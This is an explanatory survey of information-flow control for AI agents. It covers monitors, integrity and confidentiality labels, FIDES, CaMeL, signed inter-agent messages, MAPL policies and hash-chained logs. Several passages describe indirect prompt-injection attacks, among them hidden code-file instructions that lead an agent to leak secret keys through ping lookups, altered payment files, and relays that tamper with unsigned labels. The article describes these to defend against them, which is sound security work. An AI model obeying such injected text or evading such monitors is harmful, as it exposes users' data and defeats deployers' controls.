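# Signatures, trusted-source lists and deployer policy in controlling data flows between AI agents

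## What data-flow control for AI agents is

Information-flow control is a computer security technique that restricts what a program does with data according to where the data came from and who may read it. The program labels data as it enters, carries the labels over to anything derived from it, and checks them before acting. Dorothy Denning formalized the technique mathematically in 1976. In the past few years, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which read emails, web pages and files that strangers wrote and then send messages, move money or edit code for a user. The technique is harder to apply when data arrives from someone else's agent, because the receiver must decide whether to trust labels it did not attach. Digital signatures, lists of trusted sources and the rules set by each agent's operator all affect that decision.

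### Agents, tool calls and indirect prompt injection

A language model only produces text. An agent is a language model combined with an ordinary program that can act on that text. The program gives the model a task and descriptions of tools, which are functions such as "read email" or "send payment". To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which contains the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The program can then run the call or block it.

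*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI agent runs as a loop. The program sends the conversation so far to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Tool results are therefore in the same stream of text as the user's instructions.

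In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read during its work, rather than addressing the model directly, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the weakness to developers putting their own instructions and third-party data into one natural-language context, with no reliable mechanism for keeping the two apart. An attack on a chatbot may produce a biased answer, while an attack on an agent can lead it to take unwanted actions or expose private data.

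Developers can train a model to give less authority to text that comes from tools, filter the text first, or mark it so that its source stands out. These measures help, but some attacks still succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models that were then at the frontier, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a 0.5% success rate matters, because an attacker can usually try again.

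Newer models do better on tests with fixed attacks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, recorded no successful attack on GPT-5.5 in 949 attacked tasks, even with no defence around the model. They warn against reading this as immunity, because the benchmark's attacks may be weaker than those of an attacker who adapts.

This is why the defence belongs outside the model. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A robust model reduces how much the other defences have to do, they say, but security must not depend on it alone. The argument covers a model's own errors as well as attacks. Microsoft's developer blog post *Information-flow control* gives a similar rule of thumb, that whatever an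 agent can do at a user's request, it can also do through a model's mistake or an attacker's injection.

### The monitor

The outside defence is a monitor, an ordinary program that checks labels against a policy before an action runs. The policy is a set of rules that determine, from the labels, whether the monitor allows an action, blocks it or sends it to a person. The deployer (the organisation or person who runs the agent) sets the policy. Microsoft's prototype uses Rego, a general policy language. Christodorescu and colleagues use the older term "reference monitor" and require that every security-relevant request pass through it and that the model have no way to tamper with it.

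One of their case studies shows what labels add to simpler permissions. The coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its developers had mistakenly let the network command "ping" run without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could lead the agent to read secret keys and send them out through the address lookup that ping triggers. Such permissions control access to a command or a file, whereas information-flow control tracks the keys themselves. A monitor with labels could therefore have blocked the request whichever command carried it, provided its designers had counted address lookups as a way for data to leave.

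A monitor can also correctly enforce the wrong rules. Christodorescu and colleagues state that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what the user and the deployer intended, and they list verifying policies as an open research problem.

### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label marks whether an agent may rely on a piece of data when choosing its actions. Here the label is either trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label marks who may read the data, often as a list of permitted readers. Each piece of data carries both labels, and they are independent. For example, a stranger's email to one person is untrusted and private, while a company's published price list may be trusted and public.

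Labels need an order so that a program can work out the label of a summary from the labels of its sources. By the usual convention, trusted sits below untrusted, written trusted ⊑ untrusted, and "higher" can be read as "more restricted". The label of combined data is the least upper bound (⊔) of the source labels, which is the lowest label at or above all of them, so trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.

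The same interpretation applies to confidentiality. A shorter list of readers is more restrictive, so it sits higher. The least upper bound of two lists is their intersection, because only a person who may read both sources may read something made from both.

Microsoft illustrates the rule with an inbox. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures, so its permitted readers are Alex and Priya. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but has no authorisation to see them yet; its permitted readers are Alex and Marco. The agent reads both emails and then drafts a reply to Marco. The reply's confidentiality label is

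{Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not on the resulting list, so the agent is not allowed to send him the reply without approval. This example involves no attacker; the risk is that the agent might be too helpful. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply without anyone's approval.

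Nobody can yet tell precisely which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output, so Costa and colleagues are deliberately cautious and give each output the combined label of everything in the prompt. The reply would therefore carry the label {Alex} even if it contained only a greeting. Costa and colleagues point to research on narrower methods, one of which finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone.

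Choosing the starting labels also takes judgement. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its readers, while acknowledging that people may have shared it more widely. Microsoft and GitHub label files and issues from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. The private-repository rule is a sensible default, but it holds only if everyone who can write to the repository is trustworthy.

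### Endorsement and declassification

Combining data can only move labels up, so a long-running agent accumulates restrictions until it can do very little. Practical systems therefore need ways to move labels down. Endorsement deliberately changes an integrity label from untrusted to trusted. Declassification deliberately widens the set of people who may read data. If Alex looks at the blocked reply and decides that Marco may have the figures, Alex has declassified them.

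In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of endorsement. They designed a small programming language for agents in which every endorsement is an explicit instruction that a reviewer can find. They then ran an agent written in it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat work with planted injections. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and make a payment according to its contents. These tasks are impossible without endorsement because the file is untrusted and the payment tool accepts only trusted arguments. When they removed the agent's ability to endorse, its completed runs fell from 36 of 48 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

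Two attacks succeeded across 1,296 attacked runs with endorsement available. In both, the attacker had replaced the contents of a payment file and the agent had endorsed what it read. Blocking endorsement stops this attack but also stops the legitimate task, because the labels are the same whether or not the file has been altered. Garby and colleagues prove that, in their language, changing an integrity label cannot weaken the confidentiality guarantee, which limits the damage.

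### FIDES

Two designs for single agents underlie most of the later work. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds labels to the ordinary agent loop. Each tool result arrives with labels, the program maintains a combined label for the conversation, and any tool call the model requests inherits that combined label. Before a call runs, the monitor applies two policies.

The trusted-action policy lets a consequential tool call run only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. The permitted-flow policy lets a call that sends data run only if everyone who can read the destination may also read the data. If S is the set of the data's permitted readers and R is the set of the destination's readers, the condition is S ⊑ R, which for reader lists means that R is a subset of S. In the inbox example, S is {Alex} and R is {Marco}, so the check fails.

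Permitted flow alone does not prevent an injection, because untrusted text may still have prompted the call, but it limits the harm by keeping data from people who are not allowed to read it. If a deployer enforces only the trusted-action policy, data can still reach new readers, but only through calls that arose from trusted material. Costa and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that such releases are intentional.

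Under these policies, a single untrusted email in a plain agent loop makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the monitor then refuses every consequential action that follows. FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the model. When a tool result carries a more restrictive label than the conversation, the program stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then request that the program send the contents to a colleague, without reading them itself. The deployer can also relax the trusted-action policy for particular arguments, for example by requiring a message's recipient to be trusted but not its body.

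For tasks that require reading the data, FIDES uses a second, quarantined model that has no tools, a pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023. To send a summary of three emails, the main model calls the quarantined model, receives the summary as another variable, and passes that variable to the sending tool. An injected instruction can still corrupt the summary, but it cannot change who receives the message.

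Control is harder when the next step depends on what the data contains. If the user wants a calendar entry only if an email requests a meeting, FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no and then reveal that one bit to the main model. A deployer may decide that one bit is too little to carry an attack and allow the action, which amounts to endorsing the data because of its size. Garby and colleagues object that such releases are hard to audit, because a reviewer of a particular run cannot distinguish an intended exception from a leak. They add that the original evaluation of FIDES did not use this exception. Costa and colleagues deliberately limit FIDES to tracking the data that an agent sends, so it ignores what an observer might infer from the agent's choice of actions.

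The original FIDES results were obtained with GPT-4o in 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against a plain agent with no policy checks and none against any design with the checks on. When the monitor enforced the policies, the plain agent completed 37% of office tasks, down from 75% without enforcement, while FIDES completed 59%.

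### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. CaMeL settles the plan first, whereas FIDES lets the model choose each step as the conversation develops. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a planning model that receives only the user's instruction and trusted tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the whole task before seeing any untrusted data. A special interpreter then runs the program. It holds tool results as values that the planning model never reads, and records which values each new value depends on. When the program calls for a summary or an extraction, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. Before each tool call, it checks the arguments, and everything they derive from, against the deployer's policies.

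The plan gives CaMeL a property that Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step that the planning model did not write. The policy checks address the remaining attacks, such as when an attacker cannot add an email to the plan but can influence the contents of one already in it.

Much of the protection comes from the plan. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairings of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking suite and found that 97 required actions that would never appear in a legitimate plan for the task. But when given a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL's planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the untrusted file could select any action when policy checks were off.

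Turning the checks on blocked every attack in the runs that Garby and colleagues completed, but it also cut CaMeL's successful runs on unattacked banking tasks from 32 of 48 to 18 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. Committing to a plan early has a separate drawback, because the agent cannot add a step when a tool result shows that it needs one.

Garby and colleagues also found a leak in the interpreter's tracking. The interpreter raises a variable's label only when it executes an assignment to that variable. If a program skips the assignment exactly when a secret condition holds, the variable then reveals the secret while still carrying a public label. This flaw is in one implementation, and Garby and colleagues prove that their own language prevents it, but it shows that data-flow control depends on correct labels even inside a single program.

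### Data from someone else's agent

Labels need no cryptography within one agent, because the same program attaches and reads them. When data and labels travel between organisations, the receiver needs a way to tell who sent them and whether anyone altered them on the way.

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and for a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Someone who has a file's hash from a reliable source can therefore check that a copy of the file is unchanged. The hash alone doesn't show who made the file.

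A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key, who keeps that key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software computes the signature from the private key and the message, usually by hashing the message first. Anyone with the public key can then verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, but not that the message is true.

FIDES and CaMeL are both designed for a user whose instructions count as trusted and tools whose results the deployer knows how to label, which makes labelling manageable. A message from another agent doesn't fit neatly into either role. The upstream agent, which sends the message, may have built it from web pages, private files and its own user's instructions, but the downstream agent, which receives the message and acts on it, sees only the result. If the downstream agent marks everything from outside as untrusted,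 it can do little with the message. If it treats the message as a user's instruction, untrusted data may become trusted by passing from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering, and their extension, multi-CaMeL, addresses it for agents working in one hierarchy. The downstream agent could instead keep the label that the upstream agent attached, but then it relies on labelling rules and endorsements that its own deployer never saw.

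*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on provenance, the record of where data came from and what it passed through, and lists extending provenance across several agents as an open problem. Doing so raises the question of what label to give data that arrives from someone else's agent.

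## Which question each of the three checks answers

Before a receiving agent acts on another agent's message, its monitor can run three checks. Cryptography establishes whether a particular signer sent exactly this message. The receiver's trusted-source list determines whether to accept this kind of claim from that signer. The deployer's policy determines whether data with the resulting label may drive the agent's proposed action.

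Different people look after the three, and a program can verify more of the answer in one case than in another.

| | Signature | Trusted-source list | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did this signer send exactly this? | Do we believe this signer about this kind of claim? | May data with this label do this? |
| Who maintains it | Signers guard their private keys; cryptographers maintain the algorithms | The receiving organisation | The deployer of the receiving agent |
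| How often it changes | Algorithms rarely; keys on a schedule, or every session in some systems | When a partner joins, leaves or replaces a key | When the agent gets a new tool or task, or after an incident |
| What a program can verify | The whole answer | Whether the signer is on the list, but not whether it belongs there | Whether the rules allow the action, but not whether they are the right rules |

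Verifying a signature requires only computation, but it establishes only a narrow fact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, recommends that each participant sign a record of what its own agents did. The signature commits the signer to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the recorded action happened.

Each entry in the trusted-source list pairs a signer with a kind of claim, because a courier may be reliable about delivery times but not an appropriate source for a supplier's account number. A program can look up an entry instantly, but whether the entry should be there depends on contracts, past dealings and how carefully someone checked that the signing key belongs to the company.

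Some designs put the list inside the policy. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor for agents whose policy lists in advance the parties and storage locations that count as trusted sources. The same person will often write both, but it still helps to keep them separate, because a list entry applies to a source regardless of the action, while a policy rule applies to an action no matter where the data came from.

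The policy check compares labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states it formally. For each tool, the policy sets a maximum level π_f for the decision to call the tool and a maximum level π_i for each argument i. If the decision has label ℓ and argument i has label ℓ_i, the call passes when

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓ_i ⊑ π_i for every i

An argument whose maximum is "trusted" accepts only trusted data, and one whose maximum is "untrusted" accepts either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this approach with content filtering, which tests whether the text looks malicious. The monitor instead tests whether the source has enough authority for the requested action. It does this by comparing labels, which gives a definite result without the guesswork of filtering.

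### The combined rule

Suppose a message m carries a signature from signer s and makes a claim of kind c, and e is an action that relies on the claim. The receiver should allow e only if all of these hold:

- The signature verifies for m under s's public key.
- The receiver's list contains s for claims of kind c.
- The policy allows e, given m's label.

The consequence of a failed check depends on which check failed. If the signature does not verify, the receiver rejects the message because it cannot determine who wrote the text or what the original text was. If the signature verifies but the signer is not on the trusted-source list for that kind of claim, the receiver keeps the message and labels it untrusted. The agent may still file it, show it to a person or do anything else the policy permits with untrusted data. If the policy forbids an action, the message keeps its label and remains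 available for other actions.

These conditions are necessary, but a message can meet all of them and still contain a false claim, for example if an agent further up the chain endorsed something it should have doubted.

### A worked example: changed bank details

Suppose a supplier's agent tells a customer's payments agent that the supplier has a new bank account. The message contains the account number and a confidentiality label that names the supplier and the customer as the only permitted readers. The signature covers both. The customer's trusted-source list includes the supplier's finance key for claims about the supplier's own bank details. Under the customer's policy, the tool that changes a supplier's account number accepts only trusted data, and any tool that sends data out must satisfy the permitted-flow rule.

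Suppose a supplier's finance office has opened a new account, and its agent takes the number directly from the finance system. The message's signature is valid, and the trusted-source list includes the finance key for bank details, so the payments agent labels the message trusted. The update satisfies both policy rules because the account tool accepts trusted numbers and only the customer's staff can read the supplier record. The payments agent updates the record, and the next payment goes to the new account.

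If a relay between the two companies changes one digit of the account number in the message, the hash changes and the signature no longer verifies. The monitor rejects the message and records the failure without checking the trusted-source list or the deployer policy. The old account number stays in place until the supplier sends the message again.

**The signer is not listed for this claim.** The supplier's sales agent, which has its own key, sends the same correct account number. The signature verifies, but the customer lists the sales key only for prices and delivery dates. The payments agent keeps the message and labels it untrusted, so the account tool refuses the account number. A clerk sees the message and calls the supplier at a phone number already on file. Because the account number was correct, the check only added a phone call.

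The finance agent's message arrives intact and gets the trusted label. Before updating the record, the payments agent tries to send the account number to an outside firm that matches accounts to their holders. The policy does not list the firm as a permitted reader, so the monitor blocks the call. The trusted label does not cover who may see the number. The supplier could declassify the number by agreeing to let the firm read it, or the customer could update the record without the outside check.

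### Why the checks must share their results

In this example, the monitor looks up the verified signer's identity in the list, which determines the label that the policy uses. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*, argue that security fails when authentication and flow control run separately. They write about agents in vehicles, drones and robots, where the network authenticates messages and separate software runs the agent.

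Hu and colleagues argue that authentication alone does not limit what a message makes an agent do, because an authenticated message can still contain malicious instructions. Flow control could impose that limit, but it needs to know the message's source, and that information may be lost once the message has merged into the agent's context or memory. They propose attaching the verified source and integrity result to the content as a provenance label. The agent would carry this label into its memory and anything it derives from the message, and check it before any protected operation. If a step requires information from a particular class of source, the network can also use that requirement to choose which messages to admit.

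Hu and colleagues do not test this part of their design. Their simulation of a car turning left past a hidden pedestrian measures how well agents choose whom to ask and how much to send when bandwidth and computing power are limited. The case for combining the checks therefore rests on reasoning, which the bank-details example supports. Suppose the customer's mail gateway verified every signature and then passed only the text to the payments agent. The payments agent could not tell the finance agent's message from the sales agent's, so it would have to trust both or neither.

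Without authentication, flow control can give a message the wrong label. If the payments agent assigned labels according to the sender's name, anyone could get the supplier's label by writing the supplier's name on a message. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that, when people rather than agents sent the instructions, authenticating the sender of every message blocked identity-spoofing cases that a policy based only on the action missed.

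*OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a design for enforcing limits across a fleet of agents, is similarly cautious about provenance. Its enforcement software records where data came from at points it controls, such as the wrappers around tools. An agent's own account of provenance can help with debugging, but under the fixed rules it cannot by itself determine whether an action runs. The record covers only data that passes through those points. A customer has no such points inside its supplier's systems, so it must rely on what the supplier signs for anything that happened there.

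### Trust management: from names to purposes

Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy distinguished verifying a key from deciding what to trust it for in *Decentralized Trust Management* (1996). At the time, the email encryption program PGP and the certificate standard X.509 both tied public keys to names. The paper pointed out that a name does not answer the question that matters for an application, "can we trust this public key for this purpose?" To answer it, each application had to extract the name from a certificate, look it up in its own database of permitted actions, and decide whether the action was allowed. Certificates did nothing to prevent errors in that database, which could be as dangerous as errors in the certificates themselves.

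Blaze and colleagues called this wider task trust management and built a prototype, PolicyMaker, that ties keys directly to actions. An application submits a query of the form "this key requests this action". PolicyMaker evaluates it against statements of the form

source ASSERTS key WHERE filter

The filter is a small program that accepts or rejects descriptions of actions. The source is either the local policy or another party's key. A statement from another party's key must be signed with that key, but the local policy needs no signature because it comes from the receiver's own machine. PolicyMaker approves the request if it can find a chain of statements from the local policy to the requesting key in which every filter accepts the action.

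In one of their examples, an email receiver's policy accepts Bob's key for messages that give the company Bob Labs as the sender's organisation. Bob then signs a statement accepting Alice's key for messages from Alice. A message signed with Alice's key passes if it claims to come from Alice at Bob Labs but fails if it claims to come from Alice at Matt Labs, because the receiver never trusted Bob to vouch for people there. In another example, a purchase order for $800,000 passes because three company directors have signed it and the limit for three directors is $1,000,000. The bank-details list likewise accepts the sales key for prices but not for account numbers.

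Blaze and colleagues also warned against extending trust automatically. If A trusts B to vouch for keys, and B trusts C, A should not necessarily trust C. A local policy in PolicyMaker can therefore limit how many times trust passes from one party to the next.

PolicyMaker leaves signature verification to outside programs and handles the other two questions together, in a single query about a key and an action. This works when a request needs only one decision, made when it is submitted. But an agent may combine a supplier's message with other material and use the result a week later, for an action nobody anticipated when the message arrived. The list and the policy are separate checks here so that a label can keep the decision about the source attached to the data until the agent uses it.

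Blaze and colleagues did not claim that their system made policies correct. Its filters can be almost any program, so people can write policies with "unfortunate or unexpected consequences".

### DStar: labels that travel between machines

By 2008, several research operating systems could track information flow between programs on one machine. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières extended this to networks with DStar, described in *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control*. Their running example is a payroll website that uses untrustworthy code to generate tax forms. The database labels each user's records separately, so even malicious code cannot send one person's form to someone else. This is harder on large websites, which run the database, the form generator and the web server on different machines.

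Each machine in DStar has an exporter, the only program there that sends and receives DStar messages over the network. If a program with label L_S sends a message with label L_M to a program with label L_R, DStar requires

L_S ⊑ L_M ⊑ L_R

apart from exceptions for programs with the right to lower particular labels. The sending machine enforces the left half and the receiving machine enforces the right half. Neither can inspect the other's programs, so each exporter has to determine whether it can trust the other one.

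In DStar, signed certificates show which exporters are trusted with a category. Categories make up DStar's labels, and each one restricts either who may receive a message or who may have sent it. A program that owns a category can have its exporter sign a certificate stating that another exporter is trusted with that category until an expiry date. The category's name includes the public key of the exporter that created it, so a receiver can verify the whole chain of certificates without a central authority and without contacting anyone. Zeldovich and colleagues wanted to avoid that contact because even asking another machine for its credentials could leak information.

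In the bank-details example, the customer could create an integrity category for supplier bank details and certify the supplier's exporter to use it. The certificate would serve as an entry in the trusted-source list. It identifies a key, limits what the customer trusts that key for, and has an expiry date.

Zeldovich and colleagues state that the flow rule holds across two machines only if both exporters are trustworthy. A certificate proves that the category's owner decided to trust the remote exporter, but the exporter could still mislabel data or ignore the labels it receives. A supplier's agent with such a certificate could do the same.

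### Authenticated Workflows and MAPL

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, describe a system built for today's agents. It runs cryptographic and policy checks on every call to a tool, data source, language model or other agent. The caller sends its arguments, the identifier of a policy and a signature that covers both. The receiving side then works through three stages in a fixed order:

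1. It verifies the signature, which establishes who made the call and that nobody altered it.
2. It verifies that the policy identifier is the one the caller signed, so that nobody can substitute a weaker policy on the way.
3. It evaluates the policy and runs the call only if the policy allows it.

In the last stage, the receiver builds the policy itself by combining the rules of the company, business unit and team with those attached to the tool or data. The caller cannot influence the result. Administrators can add further checks afterwards, such as a program that looks for personal data. These checks may make mistakes, but they can only block calls that the earlier stages would have allowed. Without checks that use a language model, the whole process takes less than a millisecond, and verifying a signature takes about 89 microseconds.

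Rajagopalan and Rao wrote a policy language, MAPL, for these rules. A MAPL policy P has a set R of allowed resources, a set D of denied resources and a set C of constraints, such as spending limits. Policies combine by intersection:

P₁ ∩ P₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, D₁ ∪ D₂, the stricter of C₁ and C₂)

Both policies must therefore allow a call, and neither may deny it. If the customer's company policy permits payments up to €50,000 and its payment tool's policy permits up to €20,000, the limit is €20,000. Adding a policy can only narrow what an agent may do, and no other policy in the hierarchy can override a denial.

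In PolicyMaker, by contrast, each new statement can only widen what a key may do. If someone forgets to write a rule, the missing statement in PolicyMaker leaves a request without approval, whereas a missing policy in MAPL adds no constraints, so the call may go through. A deployer who relies on intersection therefore needs a restrictive base policy and some way to notice when a tool has no policy of its own.

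The trusted-source list has no exact counterpart in this system. A registry stores each agent's public key, but registration does not establish which of the agent's claims should be believed. The nearest equivalent is an attestation, which is a signed statement. In one example, a database tool requires a "researcher" attestation, so it rejects a writing agent even though the agent's signature is valid. MAPL can also require an attestation that an earlier step has finished, for example that data was anonymised before export. The paper concentrates on which operations may run and leaves data that flows through prompts and context to a companion paper. For the bank details, the customer would still need a rule or attestation about where the account number came from.

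Rajagopalan and Rao report "100% recall" with no false positives across 174 test cases, meaning the system blocked every attack they tried and no legitimate operations. The 174 cases come from 11 attack patterns in 18 variants, repeated across agent frameworks and configurations. By the paper's classification, policy blocks 10 of the 11 patterns, and the cryptographic design itself blocks only one, session hijacking.

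The result therefore depends on a policy that already forbids the harmful operation. Rajagopalan and Rao re-created an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser that used hidden instructions in a document to try to make the agent leak credentials. The attack failed because the policy denied access to credential files. Without that rule, a correctly signed call to read those files could have passed all three checks. Rajagopalan and Rao state that users supply the policy. They also assume that the central services holding keys and policies are trustworthy and that attackers cannot bypass the enforcement software.

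The tests are weakest on messages between agents. Rajagopalan and Rao sorted attacks into eight categories and implemented tests for six. They left out multi-agent attacks, one of the other two categories, on the grounds that each checkpoint verifies calls independently. That independence protects the other checkpoints when an attacker compromises one, but it does not stop a false claim that a properly registered agent signs and the receiver's policy permits. The 174 cases are good evidence that the system applies the rules it is given, but little evidence about whether a deployer will have written the right ones.

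### What a signed flow-control profile proves

An upstream agent can also sign a description of its own controls. Nucleus' *RFC*, a design document from an open-source project, proposes putting this description in the agent's "card", a signed file that introduces the agent to others. The card would list the data sources that the agent tracks and the flow rules that it enforces. For instance, the supplier might declare in the card that its finance agent treats incoming email as untrusted. The customer could verify the signature offline.

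The design has three layers, and only the signed declaration has shipped. A proposed receipt layer would tie each recorded decision to a rule on the card, so a customer could tell whether the decision came from that rule or from an unrelated policy. A proposed enforcement layer would load the declared rules when the agent starts and stop if it could not apply them. Nucleus notes that only enforcement prevents violations, and that it runs on the upstream agent's own host.

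The RFC is unusually frank about what another party can conclude from the signature and receipts. Its table comes down to the following:

| Statement about the upstream agent | Does a verified profile prove it? |
|---|---|
| The agent issued exactly this card | Yes |
| Nobody altered the profile after signing | Yes |
| A recorded decision came from a declared rule | Only with the proposed receipt layer |
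| The sequence of receipts is complete and in order | Yes, from the receipts |
| The declared rules are sound and sufficient | No |
| The host actually applies the rules | No |
| The agent makes good decisions | No; flow control tracks where data came from, not whether the model is mistaken |
| The host is honest | No; signing in software is not hardware attestation, and someone may have stolen the key |

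The customer would therefore have to decide whether to believe the supplier's claims about its own controls. These differ in kind from claims about the supplier's bank account, so they need their own entry in the trusted-source list. That entry is currently hard to write because Nucleus has no standard vocabulary for naming rules and two agents may describe the same control differently.

Even an honest supplier can forget to declare a data source in its profile, and the flow rules then do not cover data from that source. The check also examines each call separately. Unlike FIDES, it does not carry restrictions from one call to the next, so untrusted data read in one call may not restrict a later one. Withdrawing a profile is also an unresolved problem, because a customer that has stored an old card learns that it is out of date only when it verifies the card again.

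## What signatures and hash chains can establish

In the bank-details example, the supplier's signature covered both the account number and its confidentiality label. A receiver can rely on a label in this way only if the sender's signature covers it. When a message depends on the work of several agents, the last sender's signature also does not show what the earlier agents did. Several designs therefore combine signatures and hashes into longer records.

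### Signing a labelled message

A labelled message needs its content, an integrity label, a confidentiality label, the data's origin, the signer, the intended recipient, the time and a nonce, which is a random number that the sender uses only once. The two sides then proceed as follows:

1. The sender's software fills in the fields, which together form the message m.
2. It converts m into bytes, enc(m), by fixed rules that allow only one byte form for any set of values.
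3. It computes the signature σ = Sign(sk, enc(m)) with its private key sk, and sends m and σ.
4. The receiver's monitor checks that each field has the expected type and length, finds the signer's public key in its own registry, and verifies σ against enc(m).
5. It checks that the message names its own organisation as the recipient.
6. It checks that the time is recent, say within the last five minutes, and that it has not already accepted a message with this nonce.

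After these steps, the monitor looks up the signer in the trusted-source list.

The fixed byte form in step 2 prevents two kinds of error. If sender and receiver write the same fields in a different order, a genuine message fails verification. More dangerously, if software joined the fields end to end, a quantity of 1 and a price of 23 would give the same bytes as a quantity of 12 and a price of 3, so a signature on one order would be valid for the other. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a defence for agents' long-term memory, avoids both errors with canonical CBOR, a binary format with one permitted encoding for each value.

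A message may also name its signature algorithm, but the receiver should decide in advance which algorithms it accepts. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) points out that a verifier accepting any algorithm on a list is only as strong as the weakest one on it.

Step 6 needs the nonce check to stop someone from delivering the same message twice within five minutes, and the time limit so that the receiver doesn't have to remember every nonce forever. The time comes only from the sender's clock, so NovaFabric, a system that records agent runs as evidence, obtains a signed timestamp from an outside service.

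If the supplier's agent forwards a stranger's email with the label "untrusted" but its software signs only the content, a relay can change the label to "trusted" and the signature will still verify. If the customer accepts the supplier's labels, its monitor will then let its agent act on the stranger's text. The relay could also add itself to the list of permitted readers without invalidating the signature.

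Leaving out the recipient causes a different failure. Suppose the supplier's agent tells one customer that its latest invoice is cancelled, and someone forwards the message to a second customer. The second customer's monitor finds a valid signature from a listed supplier, and its agent withholds a payment it owes. The nonce doesn't help, because the second customer has never seen it, and the time is still recent if the message was forwarded quickly. Step 5 would have stopped the message if the signed bytes had included the recipient's name.

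The records in MemLineage have no recipient field. This is reasonable while they stay in one agent's memory, but a record sent to another organisation would need one. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) come closer to a recipient field in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, the companion paper to their *Authenticated Workflows*. They include the identifier of the agent's current context in each prompt's signature, so the prompt fails verification in any other context.

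### Authenticated prompts and context

An agent working on a user's request writes prompts of its own. For example, if asked to analyse quarterly sales, it might write a prompt to search a particular report for revenue. Rajagopalan and Rao sign each of these prompts and link it to its parent, the prompt that led to it. An authenticated prompt contains its text, an identifier, a policy, and the text and signature of both its parent and the root, which is the user's original request.

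The parent link lets a verifier check the previous step, while the root preserves what the user asked for. Policies intersect as in MAPL, with the parent prompt's policy included, so a derived prompt cannot regain a permission its parent lacked. The record holds only the parent and the root, so it stays about the same size however long the chain becomes. To check every step of a long chain, a verifier must fetch the prompts in between.

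These links identify which prompt the agent was working on, but not which document influenced what it wrote next. If hostile text in a report leads the agent to write a harmful prompt, the agent signs that prompt with its own key and the lineage still passes verification. The inherited policy then has to block the action. Rajagopalan and Rao also offer an optional check in which a language model scores how far a prompt has drifted from the root, but they treat that score as advisory.

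They protect the agent's context, meaning its conversation history and intermediate results, with a hash chain. After each tool call, the software computes

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)

where Hₙ is the previous hash, σ is the signature on the request that authorised the call, and ‖ joins the pieces. SHA256 is a standard hash function. If someone edits the result of the second call, the hash after that call changes, and so does every later one. Each request also carries the context's current sequence number, so an old request fails when someone sends it again.

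A hash chain reveals changes only to someone who has kept an earlier hash from a reliable source. If the software's operator deletes the last three entries, the shorter chain still verifies. The chain also preserves bad data, so a malicious web page that enters as a tool result becomes a permanent part of the history.

Rajagopalan and Rao report 1.8% overhead and "100% detection" across six categories of attack, with no false positives. These figures are limited evidence because the paper leaves the full evaluation details to appendices and describes the system's performance as consistent with that of the earlier system.

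### Merkle logs and a three-hop example

A Merkle tree lets an outside auditor check one event without downloading the entire history. Its leaves are hashes of individual events, each node above them is a hash of the two nodes below it, and the root hash at the top commits to every event.

In a log of four events with leaf hashes L₁ to L₄, N₁₂ is the hash of the first two leaf hashes combined, and N₃₄ is the hash of the last two combined. To prove that the third event is in the log, the operator supplies L₄ and N₁₂. The auditor hashes the event to get L₃, combines it with L₄ to get N₃₄, and combines that with N₁₂ to get the root. If the result matches the root that the operator signed earlier, the event is in the log. The number of hashes in a proof grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so a proof for a log of a million events needs about 20.

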